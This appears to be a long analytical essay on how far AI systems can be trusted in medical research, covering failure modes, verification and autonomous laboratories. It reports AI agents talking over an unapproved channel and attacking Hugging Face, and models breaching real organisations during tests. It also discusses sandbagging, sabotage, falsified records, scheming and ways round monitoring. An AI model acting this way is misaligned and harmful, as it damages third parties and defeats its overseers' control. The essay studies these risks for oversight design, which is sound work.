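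Better organisation alone would not close that gap, because Moderna's vaccine took 144 days just to get from the start of Phase III to authorisation. The mission's supporters want to do much of the work before an outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund that leads on vaccines, pays for prototypes against families of viruses that could cause a pandemic. When a new virus from one of these families appeared, developers would adapt the prototype, and people at high risk could receive the adapted vaccine while a large trial continued. The 2022 boosters are a reasonable precedent for this plan only where somebody has already tested a closely related vaccine in people.

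Progress has been uneven. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, researchers began a vaccine trial four days later, using doses that already existed. The outbreak ended after 14 confirmed or probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah, three of CEPI's original priorities from 2017, still have no licensed vaccine. The American cancellations also cut funding for one of the fastest technologies for adapting a prototype.

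In its foreword to a collection of project proposals, the Institute for Progress cites Warp Speed as a precedent for steering AI towards beneficial uses, and says that the vaccine came more than ten times as fast as normal. That comparison leaves out the two decades of earlier work. The institute's better argument is that markets neglect some valuable projects. It cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, that a set of achievable technologies, including better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, would save 3.6 million lives a year. Advance purchases like Warp Speed's could help with these technologies by assuring companies of a buyer.

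The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, works differently. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic labs into one platform for AI research. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and announced more than $320 million in early funding. In February 2026 it named 26 target problems in areas such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order also called for a first working demonstration on at least one problem within 270 days, by August 2026.

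Early funding for Genesis was about a fortieth of what Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020, though the laboratories and companies also contribute their own resources. The mission mostly supports the early stages of research, such as prediction, design and automated experiments, so companies would still have to pay for most of the trials and factories.

Its main target, doubling research productivity, is also hard to check. Warp Speed had a production goal measured in doses, and in February 2021 GAO reported that the programme had not yet reached it. Research productivity could mean papers, patents, approved drugs or something else, and the department could double some of these without increasing the others much.

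## How far an AI scientist would have to be trusted

Estimates of how much AI could speed up medicine assume that its work is sound, or at least that people would notice if it weren't. How well aligned the AI must be to meet that assumption depends on the job. An AI system that only suggests why a tumour might resist a drug requires much less trust than one that controls a bank account and has a dozen laboratories under contract.

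People who propose a medical job for AI do not always say which of these they mean. Most of the tools Javorsky wants to fund would leave decisions to people, while a datacentre full of Amodei's virtual biologists would probably end up running whole projects.

### Four levels of involvement

An AI system could take part in medical research at four levels, each of which usually includes the ones before it.

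- **Suggesting hypotheses.** The system proposes that a certain protein drives a disease, and a person decides whether to test the idea.
- **Designing molecules.** It produces a compound or a DNA sequence, which people make and test.
- **Directing experiments.** It chooses each experiment, interprets the result and decides what to do next.
- **Running a programme.** It has a budget, hires staff and contractors, buys supplies and plans years ahead.

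Without any bad intent, the system may be wrong or overclaim by presenting weak evidence as strong. A misaligned system could also sabotage the work, deliberately do worse than it can (AI safety researchers call this sandbagging), or pursue money, computing power or access that its job does not require. The table lists the failures that matter most at each level.

| Level | Failure | What would catch it | How late |
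|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Honest error: the protein does not drive the disease | Laboratory tests, then Phase II | Months, or more than six years |
| | Overclaiming: the cited papers do not support the idea | An expert who reads them | Hours or days |
| | Withheld effort: the system keeps its best idea back | Asking other systems and people the same question | Possibly never |
| Designing molecules | Honest error: the molecule is toxic | Cell and animal tests, then trials | Months to years |
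| | Withheld effort: the system ranks good molecules low | Random tests of the ones it rejected | Months |
| | Sabotage: the harm appears slowly | Monitoring after approval | Years, with many patients exposed |
| Directing experiments | Overclaiming: the system reports a doubtful result as solid | A second laboratory that repeats the work | Months |
| | Sabotage: the system leaves out a control or alters records | Raw data that the system cannot change | Days if someone looks, otherwise years |
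| Running a programme | Pursuit of resources: the system spends or gains access beyond its brief | Spending limits and access logs | Days or weeks |
| | Sabotage: the system spreads bad work across contractors | Auditors who deal with the contractors directly | Months, or possibly never |

An AI's honest errors about hypotheses add little new danger, because human scientists suggest wrong targets all the time. Such errors are still expensive. By the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, a target that proves wrong at the end of Phase II has taken more than six years and about $40 million in direct costs. An AI that made these mistakes slightly less often than people do would be worth having even if nobody trusted it.

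Withheld effort is harder to catch because nothing visibly goes wrong. In the earlier example, a company can test only the top ten of a thousand molecules. If the system hid 30 good molecules among the other 990, testing 50 of the 990 at random would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. If it hid only the best molecule, the chance would be 5 percent. The company would also have to find several hidden molecules before it had much reason to suspect anything worse than a mistake.

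People have to trust an AI scientist much more once it starts directing experiments. Until then, they run the tests and record the results themselves, so they have independent evidence about its work. A system that directs experiments also shapes that evidence, for example by choosing the comparison group or deciding which odd readings to discard. If it runs the whole programme, it may also choose the people in a position to object.

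Having another laboratory repeat some of an AI scientist's experiments helps expose falsified results. Suppose the laboratory repeats 5 percent of the experiments, chosen at random. If the system had falsified 50 results, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be 92 percent, but if it had falsified only one, the chance would be 5 percent. Random checks are therefore likely to expose frequent falsification but can easily miss a single falsified result that matters, so the few experiments that decide whether a drug is given to people are worth repeating every time.

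An AI system can overclaim without being dishonest. The A-Lab's software identified the lab's products too confidently, and outside chemists found the mistakes because they could examine the X-ray patterns themselves.

### Russell's cancer machine

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, imagines asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds to try. It then gives tumours to everyone alive, because the quickest way to test the compounds is on people.

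A machine can do harm without malice if its makers give it one fixed objective and leave out everything else they care about. Russell gave examples in *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast. A person fetching coffee would not kill the other customers to get served before closing time, but a machine with that fixed objective might, unless its designers had thought to rule it out. A machine told to fix the acidity of the oceans might use a chemical reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Adding a rule about oxygen would not be enough, because the next solution might poison the fish.

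Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, and to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was getting something wrong. In 2023 he told CNN that this would mean rebuilding AI on a different foundation, and that by some estimates fewer than 100 people were working on it.

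The cancer story concerns a system that runs a whole research programme with far more power than any research director has. If a system that only suggested hypotheses proposed giving everyone tumours, someone would refuse. The same flaw does less damage at lower levels. If a drug designer pursued bone density at the expense of bone strength, a trial that counted fractures would reveal it.

Unlike Russell's machine, today's leading models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and any of them can explain why it would be wrong to give people cancer. But a system can describe a limit accurately and still cross it when the limit gets in the way of its task.

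Something like this seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

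People found out late. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

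In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is more reassuring than the July attack, because the developer found the problem before releasing the model.

None of these incidents happened in a biology laboratory, and agents taking a hacking test have more reason to attack computers than agents studying mice. But an agent running a drug programme could have a similar incentive to break rules. If its task were to enrol 300 patients by March, it might alter the records of patients who did not qualify. The agent would be hard to isolate because it would need access to email, payments, supplier accounts and patient data. A model that only designed molecules could work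 without any of these, so a tendency to ignore limits would matter much less.

### Checking the work of a cleverer designer

Yudkowsky doubts that people could check even a molecule designed by an AI system smarter than they are. *AGI Ruin* argues that such a system will consider options its supervisors would never think of, and that the effects of its designs depend on a world nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell from looking at a design whether the consequences will be good.

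Yudkowsky's usual example is a DNA sequence that an AI system emails to a company that makes proteins to order. A biologist could compare the sequence with known toxins and use AlphaFold to predict the protein's shape, but could not work out everything the protein would do in a human body. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the plans for an air conditioner. They could not tell from the plans why cold air would come out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

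Yudkowsky thinks that having a second AI system check the first would fail once the systems are advanced enough to reason about each other, because the checker could approve a harmful design in return for a share of whatever the designer gained. The systems of 2026 are far less advanced than that, but the July attack is a reason to be careful about assuming that separate agents will act independently.

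Experiments address much of this problem in medicine, because they can test a result without anyone following the reasoning behind it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane did not show how it worked until 1971. If patients who take a drug live longer than patients who take a placebo, doctors can use the drug even if nobody understands the AI system's argument for it.

Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about pivotal acts. A cure for one disease does not have to save the world from unsafe AI, so people can insist on work they can test. A bad drug also usually harms only those who take it.

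The reply is weakest for products that spread. Researchers are working on gene drives, genetic changes designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, and hope to use them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A drug trial can start with 20 volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but a gene drive released in one valley might not stay there. A vaccine made from a virus that passes between people would pose the same problem. A field test of such a product could itself cause the disaster, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about having to get things right on the first critical try.

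If an AI system runs and reports the experiments meant to check its work, the results are only as trustworthy as the system, which is one reason to keep people working in the lab. Trials can also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, whoever runs them.

Testing also takes time and money, so it can cover only a few of an AI system's outputs. If a system designs 10,000 molecules and a company can afford to put three into trials, researchers will learn a lot about those three but very little about whether the system chose them well.

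### Where medicine falls among kinds of research

In the essay that follows "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith asks whether people could safely hand alignment research over to AI. He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it, which helps describe how much checking can reveal.

In some fields, researchers can measure progress with a score, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. Researchers still mostly end up agreeing, because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often disagree for centuries.

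Carlsmith puts biology in normal science, and most of medicine belongs there too. Some parts, like predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, are closer to making a number go up. An AI system can practise on these endlessly, but it may get very good at the score and no better at treating patients. A few questions are conceptual, such as whether ageing is a disease or how much risk a healthy person should accept for a longer life. An AI system could help people think about these, but no experiment would show that its answer was right.

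Carlsmith says limited experimental access to the brain makes progress in neuroscience harder. By the same reasoning, people would find it harder to judge an AI system's ideas about depression or dementia than about an infection whose microbe they can grow in a dish.

Medicine should be easier to check than some of the alignment research that Carlsmith thinks is more urgent, because parts of alignment research are conceptual. He also says that alignment research may require AI systems to think about dangerous subjects such as human psychology and computer security, and agrees that narrower science is safer in this respect. But this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because developers normally train their models on text from the whole internet, which already covers those subjects.

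Carlsmith takes some comfort from the strong commercial reasons to automate other sciences. Companies that want to automate biology, for example, will work hard on ways to judge an AI biologist, and some of those methods should also help people judge AI alignment researchers. But he worries that AI might automate AI research much earlier than the rest of science, in which case the methods would arrive too late.

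People judge a human colleague's research by examining both the work itself and how the colleague produced it. A laboratory head who can't follow every step of a postdoc's analysis still has good evidence that the postdoc is trying to get it right. Carlsmith thinks this sort of evidence may be harder to get for AI systems. In the CNN interview, Russell made the stronger claim that nobody can show large language models or their descendants are safe, because nobody knows how the models work inside. For now, people would have to base their trust in a medical AI system mainly on results they can test.

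The hardest case is an AI system that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while working to gain power. Carlsmith reports that some people think any AI system capable of serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He is not convinced, partly because a system can do a limited task well without having long-term goals of its own. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote were scheming.

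If early AI scientists turned out to be schemers, Carlsmith would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. As a temporary last resort, he would consider using them for work that people could check very thoroughly, while blocking other ways for them to do harm. He is writing about alignment research. The same approach would suit designing a small molecule that people make and test themselves, but not running a research programme, because nobody could thoroughly check years of decisions about hiring and money.

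### Competent hands and poor judgement

An AI system can be honest and still be a bad scientist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' research ability with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

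The two questions were about the personalities that language models adopt and how to detect when data have changed since a model's training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and graphics processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

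The papers were still bad. Reviewers scored one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the original authors' own, but gave up on them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no good method could exist. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

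The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, as instructed. The reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for running the model left.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by these agents to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. One agent carelessly saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files.

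The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. When they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw mostly the same failures, except that this agent spent all its money in about two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and later models may well do better.

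The results seem to conflict with the test described by the Institute for Progress, in which Anthropic's models did far better than two human researchers on an AI safety problem. But the models in that test had, in Carlsmith's terms, a number to push up, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Much of medical research involves that kind of decision.

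Giving up too early could do even more harm in a biology laboratory. Suppose an agent tests a drug on five mice and compares them with five untreated ones. Even if the drug has a large effect by the usual statistical convention (0.8 standard deviations), the experiment has only about a 20 percent chance of detecting it. An agent that dropped every drug that failed such a test would discard about four out of five drugs that work this well. With 26 mice in each group, it would discard about one in five.

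If an AI scientist mistakenly dropped a good drug, probably nobody would notice, because the drug would produce no more data, whereas further tests and trials would expose a bad drug that it had kept. From outside, the mistake would look the same as if the agent were deliberately withholding its best work.

Biology experiments are slow enough that a person could decide when to abandon an idea. AI reviewers might help too, though the study cannot show how much. They repeatedly rejected the agents' papers, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the reviewers on a mix of good and bad biology projects would be fairly cheap, since laboratories have many finished projects with known outcomes.

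## People at the bench or autonomous laboratories

An AI scientist is easier to control if people carry out the experiments it designs. Anthropic says its biology laboratory works this way. OpenAI has connected a model to a robotic laboratory, which ran tens of thousands of the reactions the model designed. Robots are faster than people and keep better records, but a person at the bench may notice that an experiment is a bad idea.

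### What people at the bench add

People at the bench slow the work down, which gives everyone more time to find a mistake. If an AI system designs 200 experiments from a wrong idea about a compound, a robotic laboratory might finish them all before anyone arrives in the morning. Ten technicians each running five a day would need four days, and one of them might notice a problem on the first day.

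Having people run experiments also means that someone trained is there to notice problems. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal from researchers at several Chinese institutions for making self-driving laboratories safer, gives the examples of a chemist who recognises the signs that a reaction is about to heat up out of control and a biologist who spots contamination. Ordinary laboratory safety rules assume that such a person is in the room.

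A person at the bench can refuse to continue, whereas a robot carries out any instruction in the right format. Anyone who wants ten skilled people to help with something harmful has to persuade or deceive all ten.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied groups that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. None of them succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Biologists depend on similar skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy. As long as only trained people have these skills, an AI system and anyone using it will need their cooperation.

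### How the safeguard weakens

People can object to an experiment only if they know what it is for. In 1944 and 1945, thousands of young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated the machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb. They did it very well, although their supervisors never told them what the machines made. A technician who receives a numbered tube and instructions to keep it at 37 degrees for an hour knows about as little about the purpose of the work.

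Splitting work among contractors makes this worse. An AI system with a budget could order DNA from one company, pay a second to turn it into protein and a third to test the protein. Each company would see a routine order. Outsourcing like this is normal in biology. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude designed proteins against 15 targets and outside firms tested them.

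People also stop paying attention to things they approve often. In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so doctors learned to ignore them. Programmers have the same problem with AI agents that keep asking for permission. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code therefore lets users review a whole plan at the start. This works less well in laboratories, because the result of one experiment often changes the next.

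Employers can also punish workers who refuse a task. American law protects workers who refuse a task that puts them in immediate danger, but it gives much less protection to those who object to what a product might be used for.

### The case for autonomous laboratories

An advocate of automation quoted by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, compares laboratory work to a car trip in which people should choose the destination but need not always drive. He also cites a 2016 survey in *Nature* of about 1,500 scientists, more than 70 percent of whom had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Robots should make experiments easier to reproduce, since they dispense the same volume at any hour and do not skip steps.

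Autonomous laboratories can also record everything they do. In 2009 Ross King's group in Wales reported on Adam, a robot that proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Its records linked 6.6 million measurements of growth to the hypotheses and experiments behind them. The researchers still confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. Few human scientists keep records that complete. Such records are useful as a check on an AI system only if the system cannot alter them.

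Software can enforce rules before an experiment starts, and a rule added after one mistake applies to every later experiment. A laboratory that relies on people has to teach that lesson to each new technician.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that setting up an experiment on an autonomous robot is surprisingly slow. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that a machine may not detect, including contamination, mixed-up samples and equipment whose behaviour slowly drifts. A robot with a badly calibrated dispenser consistently repeats the same error, and the record of a failed experiment can look like that of a successful one.

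### What happened when GPT-5 ran experiments at Ginkgo

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, runs a cloud laboratory, an automated lab that customers use remotely. In February 2026, Ginkgo and OpenAI published *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), which describes the largest experiment of this kind with clear figures on what the people and the AI each did.

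Researchers can make protein without living cells by breaking open *E. coli* bacteria and mixing the contents, called lysate, with other chemicals and DNA that encodes the protein. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that produced a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield quickly.

Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed plates of small test reactions, robots mixed and measured them, and the model analysed the yields to design the next round. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield per litre was 27 percent higher.

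People did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5's notes showed that identical reactions were giving very different yields, staff changed the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought many of the extra ingredients the model suggested.

After the third round, the researchers improved the lysate and the DNA, gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis software, and showed it the paper describing the record recipe. The results then improved sharply, but because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

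The cost figures suggest that people deserve a good share of the credit. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used smaller, fixed amounts of both in every reaction. On the paper's figures, the cost of a litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and using less lysate and DNA accounts for roughly $330 of the $390 saving. The higher yield accounts for about half of the fall in the cost per gram. GPT-5's achievement was to find mixtures that produced more protein with less lysate, but the protocol had already set how much lysate to use.

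The gain also may not carry over well to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, a standard test clearly detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Software checked every design before the robots ran it, for example by confirming that the ingredients were available and the volumes allowed. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed these checks. Two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had flaws that the checks missed. In one, GPT-5 overfilled the wells while trying to get around a fixed volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, so the wells made no protein. Staff found both mistakes only after the plates had run, and they added a rule to prevent the first from happening again.

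An error rate below 1 percent is good, and the laboratory lost only two plates to these errors. A similar unit error with an explosive or toxic chemical could have injured someone. The blog Omics! Omics! (2026) compares such agents to new graduate students. That seems fair, and laboratories do not usually let new graduate students work alone with the most dangerous chemicals.

The experiment also gives some evidence on AI reviewers, which the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored to their detriment. In the first three rounds, another language model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and the recipes kept improving in two later rounds without scoring. So the scores were not obviously useful for choosing designs, at least for this problem.

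At ten minutes a plate, one person could have reviewed all 480 plates in 80 hours, only about two working weeks out of six months. Most reactions had to incubate for about 20 hours, so that person could have reviewed the next plates while the previous ones finished.

### AutoDNA and the yeast laboratory at Chalmers

In November 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA in *Nature*. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. The system can serve several users at once and adapts its procedures to the state of the instruments. It improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA, and read the message back.

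In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, the newsletter writer Stephen Turner (2026) points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Human expertise was still necessary, but the person asking for the experiment did not have to supply it. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals.

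The experts who set up an automated laboratory build some of the skills that are hard to write down into its machines and settings, where every later customer can use them. This helps a student at a poor university, but it also removes an obstacle for someone with bad intentions. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper does not show that a novice could do dangerous work, and does not measure how much help a novice would get.

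A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has connected language-model agents to automated equipment that grows yeast and measures the chemicals in its cells. The system uses formal logic and a fixed vocabulary to restrict the agents to hypotheses that the equipment can test. It found, among other things, that glutamate, a common amino acid, made yeast grow even more slowly when the cells were also exposed to a chemical called spermine. This is a small result, but the task was more open than Ginkgo's because the system had to find relationships, not just lower a cost.

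Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of the whole field. Their roadmap, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in July, says that no AI system has yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish. In the most impressive projects, people chose the problems and ran the experiments. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think the hard part is now verifying candidate discoveries, because AI systems can produce them faster than anyone can check them.

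One of their examples is the A-Lab. The critics had disputed its claim to have made 41 new materials. According to a later correction, the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction system but not necessarily to science. The correction also removed one compound that had been in the system's training data.

### Anthropic's own laboratory

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the laboratory behind the disputed enzyme discovery. The company formed its research group in the spring of 2026 and says it wants agents to work with people at every step.

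In this project, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. An expert would have needed weeks or months to do the same work. People gave the initial instructions and did all the experiments, so the agents' speed at searching did not make the bench work any faster.

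The laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the two lowest of four, and does not handle pathogens that can infect people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's announcement for describing no outside oversight of the laboratory, though such oversight may still exist. American institutions that take federal health research money for work on engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee that includes outsiders, but a company that takes no such money can usually choose whether to have one.

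Anthropic does not seem to expect that people will always do the lab work. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Tech Brew (2025) that the eventual goal was for Claude to run experiments itself. In a Reuters interview published in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, he said using AI to automate laboratory work was at a very early stage. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention, while a spokesperson said human oversight is essential for safety. Amodei has not ruled out Claude operating equipment with suitable safeguards.

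In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory instruments. Each instrument has a file listing what it measures, which settings an agent can change and its safety limits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to test the effects of different doses about three times as fast as before.

The company also says Claude still needs expert supervision. When samples foamed during a test at the drug company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as a software bug, and the researchers had to explain that the problem was physical. A technician watching the samples would probably have seen the foam at once.

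### A safe experiment may still be a bad one

The checks at Ginkgo and in AutoDNA mostly concern operational safety, which means running an experiment without injuring people, damaging equipment or ruining the result. AutoDNA first tests its instructions in a simulation, which might catch an instruction to take a measurement before the sample is in place.

Biosecurity is about whether someone should do the experiment at all. James Zou, in a commentary on AutoDNA that Turner quotes, writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". A robot could pass every operational check while making a dangerous substance, as long as it used the right volumes and temperature and didn't spill anything.

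*Safe-SDL* shows how effective operational checks could become. Its framework defines the conditions under which a laboratory may operate, such as maximum temperatures and chemicals that must be kept apart, and places a controller between the AI system and the machines. If the system sends an unsafe command, the controller makes the smallest change to it that keeps the laboratory within those limits.

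Take a reactor that must stay below 60 degrees, with a temperature of T. The controller could enforce this rule:

rate of warming ≤ k × (60 − T)

The reactor must warm more slowly as it nears its temperature limit. If k is 0.2 per minute, it may warm by 1 degree a minute at 55 degrees, but by only 0.2 degrees a minute at 59. If the AI system sets a rate of 3 degrees a minute at 55 degrees, the controller reduces it to 1.

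Before a machine acts, the framework also reserves the equipment, simulates the step and checks it against the limits. It keeps a log and stops if anything fails. This should prevent many accidents if the sensors work and the limits are right. However, the rule above cannot detect that the reactor is making something it shouldn't. A chemist who recognised the product might refuse to continue, so a laboratory that replaces the chemist with this controller loses a biosecurity check even if it has fewer accidents.

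The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that users of a laboratory like AutoDNA could set up an operation and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that such a laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with human authorisation for some steps and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Turner wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them, control who has access, and record who authorised what. He also thinks evaluators should test the complete system, including whether its screening stops prohibited work.

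Cloud laboratories make screening more urgent because the customer and the robots may be in different countries. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that screening before a digital design becomes a physical experiment is still largely voluntary. They describe a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and to form a security consortium like the one gene synthesis companies set up. Verifying customers would be cheap, but it would not help much if a legitimate customer's AI agent ordered something without the customer's knowledge.

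Having people in the lab does not solve this problem either. At Emerald Cloud Lab in California, technicians still move samples and do some steps by hand, following instructions from software. They can see a leak or a broken tube, but they can learn little about the purpose of a stranger's experiment from one step.

### How many approvals a day

People can run every experiment themselves, approve some or all experiments before machines run them, or audit the results after machines run them. Suppose AI agents at a laboratory propose 400 protocols a day, 250 days a year, and one in 1,000 should not run because it is dangerous or improper. That makes 100 bad protocols a year. The table compares four ways of dealing with them, using invented success rates.

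| Arrangement | Staff | Time to judge each protocol | Bad protocols that run, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians run all 400, five each a day, and recognise half of the bad ones | 80 | As long as the work takes | 50 |
| Reviewers approve all 400 and recognise 30 percent | 2 | 1.8 minutes | 70 |
| Software flags 40, including 90 percent of the bad ones, and reviewers recognise 80 percent of those | 2 | 18 minutes | 28 |
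| Reviewers audit 20 at random after they have run and recognise 90 percent | 2 | 36 minutes | 100, with 4 or 5 found later |

Each reviewer works six hours a day. In the second row, reviewers have less than two minutes to judge each protocol, which may run to several pages, so they will probably approve most of them out of habit. Giving each protocol ten minutes would take 11 or 12 reviewers.

Selective approval looks best only because the software is good at deciding what to flag. If it flagged fewer than about 63 percent of the bad protocols, more bad protocols would run than with technicians. Software also tends to make the same mistake every time. If nobody had thought to flag a certain kind of protocol, all of that kind would run, whereas 80 technicians with different experience might catch some.

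Technicians would probably miss a protocol whose harm is visible only in combination with others, because each sees one piece of the work. Software could compare all 400 and detect that five harmless-looking orders add up to something worrying, if someone had specified what to look for.

Auditing doesn't directly prevent bad protocols from being run and, like the random repeats in the previous section, works best against frequent misbehaviour. If one agent were responsible for 20 of the bad protocols, the audits would have about a 60 percent chance of catching at least one of them during the year. The laboratory could then examine everything else that agent had done. But if an experiment is dangerous, discovering it the next day might be too late to prevent harm.

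Selective approval also slows machines that work around the clock. If proposals arrive evenly and reviewers work an eight-hour day, about 27 of the 40 flagged protocols arrive outside working hours and wait up to 16 hours. This hardly matters for a reaction that takes 20 hours, but it would seriously delay an agent that adjusts an experiment every few minutes.

The roadmap suggests that an agent's freedom should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as evidence of its reliability does. It also recommends checking high-stakes actions against measurements the agent does not control. On that principle, a laboratory could let agents adjust the ingredients of a protein mixture and audit the changes afterwards, since the worst likely outcome is a wasted plate. A new toxic compound would need a person's approval. Work on a virus that spreads between people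 would need trained staff who know exactly what they are making and why, even if that means running five experiments a day instead of 400.

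## Whether the power to cure can be separated from the power to harm

A careful laboratory can stop a dangerous experiment on its own premises, but it cannot control what people elsewhere do with advice from the same AI system. Much medical knowledge is dual use, meaning people can use it to help or to cause serious harm. If developers could build AI that knew how to cure but not how to harm, medicine would be a much safer early job for it. So far they can do this only in part, and their success depends on the kind of AI.

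### Why the two powers come together

Drug designers spend much of their effort avoiding toxic compounds. To help them do this, a model has to learn what makes a compound toxic. A model that predicts liver damage, for example, has to learn from compounds that cause it.

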